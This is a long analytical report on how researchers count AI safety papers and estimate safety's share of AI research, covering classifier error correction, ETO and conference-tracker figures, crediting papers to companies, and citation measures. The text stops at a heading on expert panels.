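1. They listed keywords for three areas of safety: robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which an AI system infers what people want instead of following a goal that someone wrote down.
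2. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers used one of the keywords and at least half of the papers were about AI.
3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each cluster and kept 13 clusters that seemed to focus on safety.
4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13, and kept the eight clusters in which at least 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

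The eight clusters contained 15,197 papers. Since CSET's mostly-AI clusters contained more than 1.9 million papers, Toner and Acharya concluded that safety research might make up less than 1% of AI research.

Not all of the 15,197 papers were about safety. Toner and Acharya estimated the relevant share of each cluster to within about ten percentage points, and their estimates ranged from 62% for a cluster on how people can help train robots to 96% for one on adversarial examples. Multiplying each cluster's size by its relevant share gives about 12,700 safety papers. (An appendix gives lower shares for two of the clusters, which would reduce the total to about 12,400.)

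The method also misses papers. By the same calculation, the five clusters that Toner and Acharya rejected in the last step contained about 530 relevant papers, and an unknown number were in clusters on other subjects. Another cluster, on the risks and future of AI, failed the second step because fewer than half of its papers were about AI. Excluding it left a fairly serious gap in the count, because it contained *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out a technical agenda for the field.

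Clusters are also hard to follow over time, because new papers bring new citations that change their boundaries. By the time Toner and Acharya published their results, CSET had updated its map and their eight clusters no longer existed in the same form.

### Classifiers trained on rough labels

A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, usually needs many labeled examples to learn from, and labeling them by hand is slow. ETO instead wrote simple rules that label articles automatically. A rule might label an article as being about safety if its title contains "value alignment".

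ETO tested the rules on some of its hand-labeled articles and kept the 83 that were each correct for at least 74% of the articles they labeled. Most were based on words or patterns in the text, or on a range of publication years, and 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. Articles received about five labels on average, and roughly one in ten received conflicting labels.

ETO's software combined these into one rough label for each article and trained a classifier on those labels. Some of the training articles came from an additional 15,000 AI articles that nobody had labeled by hand.

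A rule that is wrong a quarter of the time can still be useful, because other rules may outvote it, but only if they make different mistakes. If ten rules all treat statistical uses of "robust" as a sign of safety research, the classifier will learn to do the same. When ETO tested the finished classifier on hand-labeled articles, it had a precision of 73.1% and caught 79.8% of the articles labeled as safety research.

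### Language models

More recent counts use a language model to sort papers by title and abstract according to a written definition. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the 2026 conference tracker, used DeepSeek V4 Flash for this. The model needs no training examples, can recognize a topic without any particular keyword, and can give a reason for each decision. Anyone who objects to the definition can change it and run the count again. A language model is therefore probably the best choice for a new count, provided that someone tests it.

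The testing matters because the same model can do better on one topic than on another. When Aiken and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, it found all of the papers in their sample on developing large language models, but only 73% of those on designing and making computer chips. Its precision was similar, at 88% for language models and 86% for chips. These results don't show how well a model would find safety papers, which are probably harder to define than chip papers.

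Researchers can also combine methods. Roytburg and Miller narrowed their corpus by keyword, then gave the remaining papers to a language model. This reduces the cost of running the model but misses any safety paper that matches no keyword. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* collected about 350 safety papers, found about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and used the model Claude to pick out and read about 3,000 that were clearly on safety. This citation-based method probably misses work by people who don't cite the established literature, and it underrepresents blog posts.

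### Correcting the total

Every classifier misses some safety papers and wrongly includes some others. Its sensitivity is the fraction of safety papers that it catches, and its specificity is the fraction of other papers that it correctly leaves out. Someone who knows both can correct the observed share, which is the share of papers that the classifier labeled as safety:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

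Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains it for medicine, where researchers want to know how common a disease is but have only an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to labels from a language model. The observed share is a mixture of correct labels and false alarms:

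observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction.

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 papers, 2,000 of them on safety, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It correctly labels 1,800 of the safety papers. It also mislabels 5% of the other 98,000, or 4,900 papers, as safety papers. The observed share is therefore 6,700 out of 100,000, or 6.7%, although the true share is 2%. The formula recovers the true share: (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02.

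Nearly three-quarters of the papers this classifier labels as safety are about something else, even though its specificity is 95%. When safety papers are rare, even a small error rate on the other papers can produce more false positives than correct labels.

Small errors in the specificity also change the corrected share a lot. If the evaluator in this example assumed a specificity of 96%, the formula would give 3.1%. At 94% it would give 0.8%, and at 93% it would give a negative share, which is impossible. Errors in the sensitivity matter much less. Changing it from 90% to 80% raises the answer from 2% to 2.3%.

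A negative result means that the observed share is smaller than false alarms alone should have produced, so either the error rates are wrong or the sample is unrepresentative by chance. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) set such results to zero. It measured its classifier's error rates on only 164 of 65,704 items, so it had to assume that the same rates applied to the rest.

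*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) warns that the correction works only if the hand-labeled sample is large and resembles the material to be counted. When the paper used the formula to compare two experimental conditions, the corrected difference could have been from about −15 to +20 percentage points, so it was unclear which condition had the higher rate.

Rare topics can require a very large hand-labeled sample. In the example of 100,000 papers, hand-labeling 1,000 papers that aren't about safety would measure the specificity to within about 1.4 percentage points. The corrected share could then be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.5%. Narrowing that range to 1.7–2.3% would take about 29,000 hand labels.

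There is a cheaper way, which is to sample the classifier's two piles separately:

true share = observed share × precision + (1 − observed share) × share of safety papers among the rejected

Suppose someone reads 500 of the 6,700 papers that the classifier labeled as safety and 1,000 of the 93,300 that it rejected. They would expect about 27% of the first group and 0.2% of the second to actually be about safety. The estimated share would then be 0.067 × 0.27 + 0.933 × 0.002, or about 2%, and the true share would very probably lie between 1.6% and 2.7%. This method takes 1,500 labels instead of 29,000, so it seems better for a one-off count, but someone who wants to use the same classifier on a new corpus would have to sample again.

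### Which counts publish their error rates

None of the four counts in this table, one for each method, comes with both of the error rates that the correction formula needs.

| Count | Method | Published error figures |
|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Keywords | About 90% of sampled results were on topic |
| Toner and Acharya | Citation clusters | Relevant share of each cluster, to within 10 points |
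| ETO | Classifier trained on rough labels | Precision 73.1%, sensitivity 79.8% |
| Conference tracker | Language model | None in its write-up, though it publishes the model's instructions and reasoning |

The first two rows don't cover the safety papers that the searches missed.

ETO comes closest to reporting a specificity. It gives a combined accuracy score for safety and non-safety articles, which implies a specificity of about 87% on its test set, where about 31% of the articles concerned safety. The specificity for the whole corpus must be higher, at least about 97%, because ETO reports that only 2% or 3% of AI articles concern safety. If the classifier had mislabeled 13% of the non-safety articles in the corpus, the reported share would have been at least 13%.

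The difference probably arose because many of ETO's hand-labeled articles were close to safety in subject, and such articles are the hardest to classify. Most AI articles, such as one about detecting tumors in scans, are easy to rule out. Only a random sample of the whole corpus would give the specificity the formula requires.

### ETO's estimates

ETO has published estimates for three overlapping periods.

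| Period | Safety articles | Share of AI articles | Share with US authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | About 2% | 40% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% | 30% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | About 3% | 21% |

The first row comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which described safety research as a drop in the bucket of AI research. Safety research grew 315% between 2017 and 2022, while AI research as a whole grew 121%, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Safety's share must therefore have nearly doubled over those years, which the single figure of 2% does not show. The second row comes from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which found that safety research grew 312% between 2018 and 2023.

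The total and share for the third period are calculated from ETO's other figures. ETO's latest Research Almanac lists 11,829 safety articles with US authors, or 21% of all safety articles, so the total is about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. Safety articles are therefore about 2.8% of AI articles.

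This may not be much of a rise from the earlier 2%. ETO's numbers for 2017 to 2022 imply about 1.25 million AI articles, and 30,000 of 1.25 million is 2.4%.

The true share could easily be higher or lower than 2.8%. If the classifier's sensitivity over the whole corpus is 79.8%, as it was in ETO's test, the correction formula gives a true share of 1.0% at 98% specificity, 2.3% at 99%, and 3.5% at 100%. ETO warns that the classifier sometimes produces false positives and that all of its safety figures are estimates.

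The three rows don't form a reliable trend either. The US share fell by about half, but the periods overlap so much that a real change of this size is hard to believe. The number of articles with US authors also fell, from about 13,500 implied by the second row to 11,829 in the third. It should have risen, because the third period replaces 2018 with 2024, and ETO also reports that US output grew 66% from 2019 to 2024. Between the two rows, ETO changed its databases and its method of matching authors to organizations, which probably explains most of the fall.

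Comparisons within the latest release are more reliable. China has 12% of safety articles, second to the United States, followed by Germany with 5% and the United Kingdom and India with 4% each. India's output grew 1,481% from 2019 to 2024, and China's grew 365%. An article with authors in two countries counts for both. Some articles aren't counted for any country because they lack information about their authors' organizations.

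### The conference tracker

The 2026 tracker covers every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences: ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers (4.2%) as safety papers.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
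| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold and their share about 25-fold. The share rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, when it nearly tripled. The missing NeurIPS papers probably don't affect the 2026 share much, because the three conferences have had similar shares.

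Most of the growth came from researchers outside the organizations that specialize in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to a safety organization or funder on the tracker's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with full text available (16%) had such a connection.

Mislabeled papers probably can't explain the rise. The model labeled only 9 of 2,701 papers as safety in 2019, so even if all nine labels were wrong, it wrongly labeled 0.3% of that year's papers as safety. At the same rate, no more than about 40 of the 999 papers it labeled as safety in 2026 would be mistakes, and the true share would be at least 8%. If the model also missed a fifth of the safety papers, the true share would be about 10%. This argument assumes that the error rate stayed the same, but it may have gone up. Conferences now accept many more papers about language models, and a paper on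 making a chatbot follow instructions is easier to mistake for safety research than a 2019 paper on recognizing images.

*Whose Safety?* found that 3.1% of papers at the ten conferences it covered from 2020 to 2025 were about safety, close to the tracker's 3.2% for the same years. This is only a partial check on the tracker, because the two counts could share some mistakes. In *Whose Safety?*, 59% of the papers came from the tracker's three conferences, and both counts relied on language models reading abstracts.

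The safety papers divide among the tracker's 17 subfields as follows:

| Subfield | Papers | Subfield | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Alignment training | 457 | Agent foundations | 27 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Control | 9 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model organisms | 5 |
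| Dangerous-capability tests | 55 | Biological risk | 3 |
| Monitoring | 53 | AI welfare | 2 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | | |

Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check, and agent foundations is the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act. The four largest subfields account for 73% of the papers. Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. There were almost no papers on dangerous capability tests, deception or monitoring in the early years.

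More people may work on control and model organisms than the few papers in this table suggest. The tracker's creators say that much safety research appears in workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which they didn't count. They also couldn't count papers that the conferences rejected or that nobody submitted. The missing work may well differ in subject from the accepted papers, since conference reviewers are likely to favor topics with established methods and benchmarks. Some researchers don't publish at all. Juric and colleagues noted in 2020 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, had decided to keep most of its work private for security reasons.

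The tracker's creators therefore say their results measure how far safety has become part of mainstream AI research, rather than the safety field as a whole.

### Why 2% and 8.3% aren't comparable

ETO's 2% for 2017 to 2022 and the tracker's 8.3% for 2026 differ in at least three ways besides the date, so readers can't conclude from them that safety's share of AI research quadrupled.

ETO's share is lower than the tracker's, even though ETO defines safety research much more broadly, because it divides by a much larger and more varied total. ETO found about 24 times as many safety papers as the tracker (56,000 against 2,328). But its total of two million AI articles includes nearly 200,000 on medicine, and many others in which researchers apply existing AI methods to practical problems and have little reason to write about safety. The tracker's total contains only papers from three selective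 conferences on machine learning itself.

The third difference is that ETO combines six years into one figure, and in a growing field the early years lower the average. Combining the tracker's figures for the same years, 2019 to 2024, gives 585 safety papers among 31,566, or 1.9%. ETO's figure is about 2.8%, so the tracker's share is lower than ETO's over the same period.

The tracker's own series is much better evidence of growth, because it uses one definition throughout and covers the same three conferences every year except 2026, which lacks NeurIPS. But its 25-fold rise applies only to those conferences. To find out whether safety's share of all AI research has risen as fast, someone would have to run one classifier, with one definition, on a corpus as broad as ETO's and report the results by year.

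## Comparing companies by their publications

Comparing companies by their publications requires deciding which papers belong to which company and then finding them all. It can be hard to assign a paper to one company because company researchers often write with people at universities. Papers are also hard to find when companies publish them only on their own websites, as they do with some of their work.

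### Crediting a paper to an organization

Suppose a paper has five authors. The first, second and fifth work at a large university, the third works at a small university, and the fourth works at an AI company. There are four common ways to credit the paper:

- The first author's organization gets the whole paper. In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work.
- The organization that led the research gets the whole paper. Someone has to judge which one that was, and it isn't always the first author's.
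- Every organization with at least one author gets a whole paper.
- Each organization gets a fraction of the paper equal to its share of the authors, which is called fractional counting.

If the large university led the research, the credit works out as follows:

| Rule | Company | Large university | Small university | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lead organization | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
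| Any affiliation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional counting | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |

The rule for counting papers can change which company ranks higher. Suppose one company has a single author, never the first, on each of ten five-author papers, while a rival writes four papers entirely on its own. If a company gets full credit for any paper with at least one of its authors, the first company leads 10 to 4. If credit is split equally among a paper's authors, the rival leads 4 to 2. If only the first author's company gets credit, the rival leads 4 to 0.

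The difference is large for real companies too. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the conference tracker, searched the first pages and acknowledgments of about 2,300 safety papers for the names of safety organizations, programs and funders. A language model then checked each match and picked the organization that had led the work. Google DeepMind led 42 papers, which put it third behind MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors (48 papers), and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal (46). Counting every paper with an affiliated author instead puts the companies on top, with Google DeepMind on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

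The ranking of lead organizations slightly favors nonprofits. The tracker's creators credited a fellowship program even if a paper mentioned it only in the acknowledgments, but they credited a company only if its own authors led the paper. They say they were lax with non-corporate organizations, which gave Mila some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored. They also estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations. The gap of six papers between MATS and Google DeepMind therefore means little. These problems are much too small to explain the gap between 42 and 107, which mostly reflects how often company researchers co-write or mentor work that people elsewhere lead.

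Fractional counting seems best for comparing how much research companies do. The credits add up to the number of papers, and a company doesn't get full credit for a paper when it contributed only one of five authors. The main fault of this method is that it treats all authors as equal, so a researcher who did nearly everything gets the same credit as one who commented on a draft. Counting every paper with at least one author from the company is better for showing how widely its researchers take part in the field. It makes sense to report both counts, since both can be calculated from a record of each author's organization.

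None of the four rules adjusts for company size. *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, a collection of research relevant to existential risk, argues that a smaller company deserves more credit for the same amount of research, but that company size is too hard to measure. The list's author also thinks that most of the credit belongs to the researchers, and that companies help by paying them and giving them access to powerful models, but do harm by making them publish less. The list mostly ignores collaborations with outsiders, an omission its author calls "pretty bad".

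### Finding a company's papers

Databases of scholarly papers cover some AI companies very poorly. OpenAlex, a free catalog of research, contained no papers from Anthropic when Strauss and colleagues used it. In *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen found so little from OpenAI in the same catalog that they identified another 82 works by hand. Their data ended in June 2023, and they considered Anthropic too new to include in their publication figures.

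Gaps like these may affect ETO's ranking of companies, which counts safety articles with at least one author from the company. From 2019 to 2024, Microsoft had 326, IBM had 241 and Amazon had 194. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten, although Baidu, in tenth place, has only 76. ETO's broad definition of safety research probably helps large, varied companies such as IBM. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, often publish research on their own websites, where a database of scholarly articles may miss it.

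The Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues counted papers and preprints from 317 private AI companies worth more than $1 billion, as Xu (2026) reports in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese news article. They included work on any subject if its first or corresponding author (the one who handles questions about the paper, often a senior researcher) worked at one of the companies. They found 2,077 papers, and more than half of the companies had none. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight of them had published five or more of these papers. The study didn't count blog posts or technical reports, which many AI companies now prefer because peer review can take months or years.

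Anyone comparing these companies therefore also has to collect research from their websites. But each company decides what to put on its site and what to call it. For example, Anthropic has listed a roundup of small interpretability results as a paper. Another company might have published the same material as a blog post or never released it.

### What three companies published from 2022 to mid-2024

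Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They looked through the companies' websites, then searched a preprint server for papers with a first author at one of the companies and certain safety terms in the title. They placed each paper in the one category that fit it best. The papers covered nine of their 11 categories:

| Approach | Papers |
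|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning | 2 |
| Model organisms | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Control of untrusted systems | 0 |

The four most common approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers. The counts of zero are less reliable. Delaney and colleagues point out that DeepMind had done relevant work on interactions between AI systems, including *Melting Pot*, a set of tests for cooperation and similar behavior. Their search missed this work because the first author worked elsewhere, the company's website didn't link to the paper, or the title lacked the words they searched for. One reader who knew DeepMind's interpretability research estimated that an early version of the data missed about half of it. The first version of the study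 also left out some relevant papers because of a coding error, which Delaney and colleagues corrected in September 2024.

Because companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also considered what each approach would do for a company. It might improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulations, or make its products more useful. They identified three approaches with few or no papers that companies were unlikely to gain much more reason to pursue:

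- Model organisms. News that a company has deliberately built a deceptive AI system could alarm the public and encourage regulation. The research might also make the company easier to sue, since a court is more likely to find a company negligent if it knew how its products could be unsafe.
- Multi-agent safety. If systems from several companies cause harm by interacting, it may be unclear which company is to blame, so each has less reason to prevent it.
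- Safety by design. This is long-term research, and the systems it produces may be less capable than others, at least at first.

Delaney and colleagues suggest that these approaches may progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or universities support them. This prediction is more useful to a funder than paper counts alone, because a company may study a topic intensively in private without publishing anything on it. But it covers only three unusual companies and leaves out the values of their staff and leaders. Anthropic researchers pioneered work on model organisms, and Delaney and colleagues thought the company might continue it despite the incentives. Anthropic has since published more of this work, including an open-source version of a model with a hidden objective for other researchers to study.

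### Do companies publish a larger share on safety than universities?

Delaney and colleagues collected only safety papers, so we can't use their 80 papers to work out what share of the companies' research was about safety. Strauss and colleagues collected other research too. They found 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 were about safety and reliability, which they defined broadly.

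| Group and method | Safety papers | All generative AI papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, whole papers | 383 | 2,540 | 15.1% |
| Companies, fractional counting | 255 | 1,527 | 16.7% |
| Universities, whole papers | 795 | 6,899 | 11.5% |
| Universities, fractional counting | 438 | 3,578 | 12.2% |

Strauss and colleagues give the fractional shares as 16% for companies and 12% for universities. One of their tables has a row called "All Generative AI", with 1,272 papers for companies and 3,140 for universities, but this row leaves out the safety papers. Dividing by these totals would give 20% and 14%, which are too high.

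Fractional counting makes the totals much smaller but hardly changes the shares, because it reduces the counts of safety papers and other papers by similar proportions. Strauss and colleagues assign each author to just one organization, choosing one of the 11 they are studying if possible. In the example of the five authors, suppose the company is one of the 11 but neither university is. If the first author also worked part-time at the company, the company's credit would rise from 0.2 to 0.4.

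The companies' larger share doesn't show that their researchers spend more of their time on safety. Universities usually want their researchers to publish whatever they can, while companies have commercial reasons to hold back work on capabilities. The five companies published 1,272 papers on subjects other than safety. If they held back about 560 more, or 44% as many as they published, then counting those papers would lower their safety share to the universities' 12.2%. That doesn't seem implausible, though the number would have to be larger if the companies also held back safety papers.

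Strauss and colleagues added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not from Meta's, so they probably undercounted Meta's research. They also seem to have missed the final version of a famous OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback. For most companies, they included only papers with words such as "language model" or "transformer" in the title or abstract, but they counted all research on Anthropic's and OpenAI's sites as generative AI research.

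Strauss and colleagues' comparison of subjects may be more useful than their comparison of shares. Corporate safety research was mostly about alignment and testing, while universities did most of the research on ethics and bias. They also searched all the papers for high-risk subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and false statements by models. With fractional counting, these subjects appeared in 67 of the companies' papers (4%) and 217 of the universities' (6%). Six corporate papers dealt with behavior such as flattery or persuasion, and no paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots.

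Companies may have studied these problems without publishing the results. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to publicize findings that could hurt sales or help someone sue them. But outside researchers can't build on unpublished results, so it makes little difference to them whether a company studied a problem in secret or never studied it.

### Has Anthropic's safety share fallen?

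People who work on AI safety generally expect Anthropic to devote more of its research to safety than its competitors do. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) checked whether the companies' publications match this expectation, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, but the DeepMind index starts in 2023.

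A language model read each title and estimated the probabilities that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety research if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a curve to estimate how each company's safety share changed over time. OpenAI's share rose, DeepMind's rose slightly, and Anthropic's fell, which Finke called the biggest surprise in the data. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone looking only at recent publications might rank it level with OpenAI.

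The sample is small for such a conclusion. Anthropic's 86 posts average about 17 a year, so relabeling three posts would change a typical year's share by 18 percentage points. The language model received only the titles, which can be vague. Readers also raised three objections to the choice of publications.

Finke's program didn't collect posts from Anthropic's separate alignment research blog. A reader listed 15 posts that appeared only there, including one on "subliminal learning", in which one model passes its traits to another through data that seem unrelated to them. Leaving out these posts makes Anthropic's safety share look too low. Because they date from late 2024 and 2025, it also exaggerates its fall.

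Another objection was that DeepMind does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its chatbots. This work adds to its total and makes its safety share look low compared with those of companies that mainly build language models. The problem affects Finke's comparison between companies but not the trend at Anthropic.

The same problem could soon affect OpenAI much more. In October 2026 it released about 700 mathematics papers written by AI (IBTimes UK, *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research*, 2026). If OpenAI had published 100 other papers that year, half of them on safety, including the mathematics papers would cut its safety share from 50% to about 6%, even though it had done the same amount of safety research. A comparison of AI developers should probably leave out such papers, or at least report the share with and without them.

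The most serious objection was that companies seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable. This inflates the safety share of their publications, as with the secretive lab whose papers were 60% about safety. It also means that a change in secrecy can look like a change in priorities. OpenAI's apparent improvement could be partly due to growing secrecy, and Finke suggests that Anthropic's share may have fallen because its capabilities teams had started to publicize more of their work.

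A hypothetical example shows how much these omissions could matter. In an early year, a company publishes 20 posts on its main research page, 14 of them on safety. In a later year, it publishes 40 there, 18 of them on safety, and another 15 safety posts on a separate blog. In each of those years, it also completes 60 capabilities projects that it keeps secret.

| What is in the count | Early year | Later year |
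|---|---|---|
| Main research page | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Main page and safety blog | 14 of 20 (70%) | 33 of 55 (60%) |
| All of these and the secret projects | 14 of 80 (18%) | 33 of 115 (29%) |

The safety share falls sharply if only the main page is counted, falls less if the blog is included, and rises if the secret projects are included too. If the company had completed 200 secret projects in the later year instead of 60, the share would have fallen to 13%. An outsider can add the missing blog posts but can't know how many secret projects the company completed.

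Finke's data do support the narrower conclusion that safety takes up a smaller part of Anthropic's main research page than it used to. This may reflect how the company wants people to see it. The smaller share doesn't show that Anthropic does less safety research, or even that it publishes less of it, since the number of safety posts can rise while their share falls, as happens at the invented company.

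The data can't support a ranking of the three companies. A paper in DeepMind's index may take months of work, while a blog post may take days, and Finke considers this the study's biggest fault. Finke thinks DeepMind's figure is probably closer than the other two to the share of researchers' time spent on safety. Using preprints for all three companies and weighting each paper by its number of authors would both help, but neither would reveal the secret projects.

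### Safety work that never becomes a paper

When a company releases a model, it may also publish a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. System cards can contain a great deal of safety research, but Strauss and colleagues excluded them from their count. Counting each card as one paper wouldn't be much better, because a card with dozens of tests would count the same as a short paper on a single test.

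It may be better to ask how many of a company's models come with published safety results. *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, a 2026 article in the China Economic Review, reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, did this for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published results to a specific model for 31 releases, and only nine of those had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The companies may have tested some of these models privately, so the figures only measure disclosure. They also count a minor update the same as a major new model.

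Paper counts also handle software tools and datasets badly. Hundreds of outside researchers may use a company's program for testing whether models deceive people, but the program adds one to the count if the company wrote a paper about it and nothing if it didn't. *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* includes such releases along with papers. A count that does this should report each type separately, since there is no obvious way to decide how many papers a dataset is worth.

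Companies also build safeguards for their own products, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and their engineers may put a lot of work into these without writing about them. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection, although companies release chatbots with such systems in place.

Some research stays private for security reasons. Delaney and colleagues expect this to affect robustness research in particular, because a paper on defending a model can also teach attackers how to get around the defense. Most interpretability research is less risky to publish. Robustness may therefore be less neglected than it appears from its ten papers. A company that specializes in defenses could also look worse than one that specializes in interpretability, even if both do the same amount of safety research.

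Other research stays private for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to an excerpt on the technology news site Slashdot. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that the company had also blocked some papers that revealed weaknesses in other companies' models, to avoid seeming hostile. DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. The embargo probably holds back mostly capabilities research, which makes safety look like a larger share of DeepMind's research, but blocking papers about weaknesses has the opposite effect because those papers are safety research.

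Anthropic seems to separate the two kinds of work more deliberately. The security researcher Carlini writes in *Career update* that after talking for more than twenty hours with people at all levels of the company, he had the impression that Anthropic doesn't publish its work on training models and designing products, but believes that safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. A company with this policy could publish almost only safety research while spending most of its effort on capabilities.

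Delaney and colleagues mention that researchers may also leave work unpublished simply because they don't want to write a paper. Negative results are especially likely to go unwritten, although they could save another team weeks of work.

A company that publishes little safety research may also do little in private. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said companies had often not deployed safeguards for models in internal use. Crediting companies for safety work that outsiders cannot see would reward the most secretive ones. It is fairer to count only what a company has shown, label the result as published safety research, and list separately any private work that an independent auditor has confirmed.

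## Judging whether the research is good and improves safety

Counting papers doesn't measure how good they are. If one of a lab's safety papers introduces a defense that every major AI developer adopts, and another repeats a familiar experiment on a slightly larger model, each adds one to the count. A forum post about the IAPS study of three companies' papers calls counting crude for this reason, and says the state of the art was to count papers and perhaps ask friends for their impressions.

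An evaluator can instead count citations, ask a panel of experts, or look for changes in AI systems.

### How often people cite safety papers

A citation is some evidence that another researcher found a paper useful. ETO found that the average safety article from 2017 to 2022 had 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. The safety articles had more citations even though they were probably newer and had less time to collect them, since safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole. The difference may exist because AI researchers have less reason to cite the many AI articles about practical applications.

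A few articles receive most of the citations. In ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, safety articles with US authors averaged 48 citations. The 14% that ETO lists as top-cited averaged 235, so they received 68% of the citations. The rest averaged about 18. An organization's average citations per article can therefore depend on whether it published one or two highly cited papers.

Companies do better than universities on citations. Strauss and colleagues divided both the credit for each paper and its citations among the authors' organizations. Generative AI papers averaged 78 citations at the five companies and 22 at the six universities. Google DeepMind averaged 72, Anthropic 131 and OpenAI 278. For safety and reliability research alone, each of these three companies had far more total citations than any of the universities. Company papers were also more likely to be among the most cited 1%,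 even after Strauss and colleagues adjusted for subject.

Their search missed OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Adding it would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 to about 30,700 and its average per paper from 278 to about 470. It would also greatly increase OpenAI's citations for safety research, but only if training on human feedback counts as safety research.

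### What citations miss

Older papers have had more time to collect citations. One way to correct for this is to compare each paper only with others from the same year. ETO does this in its list of top-cited articles, which contains the most cited tenth of each year's articles. The last column of this table shows what share of each country's safety research is on that list.

| Country | Growth in safety articles, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Share of articles that are top-cited |
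|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 48.1 | 13.9% |
| China | 365% | 35.5 | 13.5% |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 37.8 | 12.7% |
| Germany | 139% | 32.3 | 10.2% |
| India | 1,481% | 13.0 | 4.3% |

Chinese articles average 26% fewer citations than American ones, but they are almost as likely to be among the most cited for their year. Most of the gap is probably because China's articles are newer. India's articles are newer still, but they also do worse when compared with others from the same year.

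Citation counts also depend on the size of the field. Far more researchers publish on interpretability than on control, so a control paper has far fewer people who might cite it. To correct for this, an evaluator can divide a paper's citations by the average for its field and year. Suppose interpretability papers from 2022 average 40 citations and control papers from 2025 average 4. An interpretability paper with 60 citations then scores 1.5, and a control paper with 12 scores 3. This correction is unreliable for very small fields, because a single popular paper can change the average a lot.

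No correction of this kind can separate popularity from value to safety. Many people who cite OpenAI's paper on following instructions probably want more useful chatbots. Some people cite papers to criticize them, and a benchmark can collect thousands of citations because it is convenient to use.

Citation databases also miss work that appears outside journals and conferences. Strauss and colleagues searched Google Scholar for missing citation counts and still had none for 43 papers. An engineer who uses a company's safety tool every day may never write a paper that cites it. So citations are a reasonable way to find a field's influential papers, but they work poorly for ranking companies that publish in different places.

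### Grades from a panel of experts

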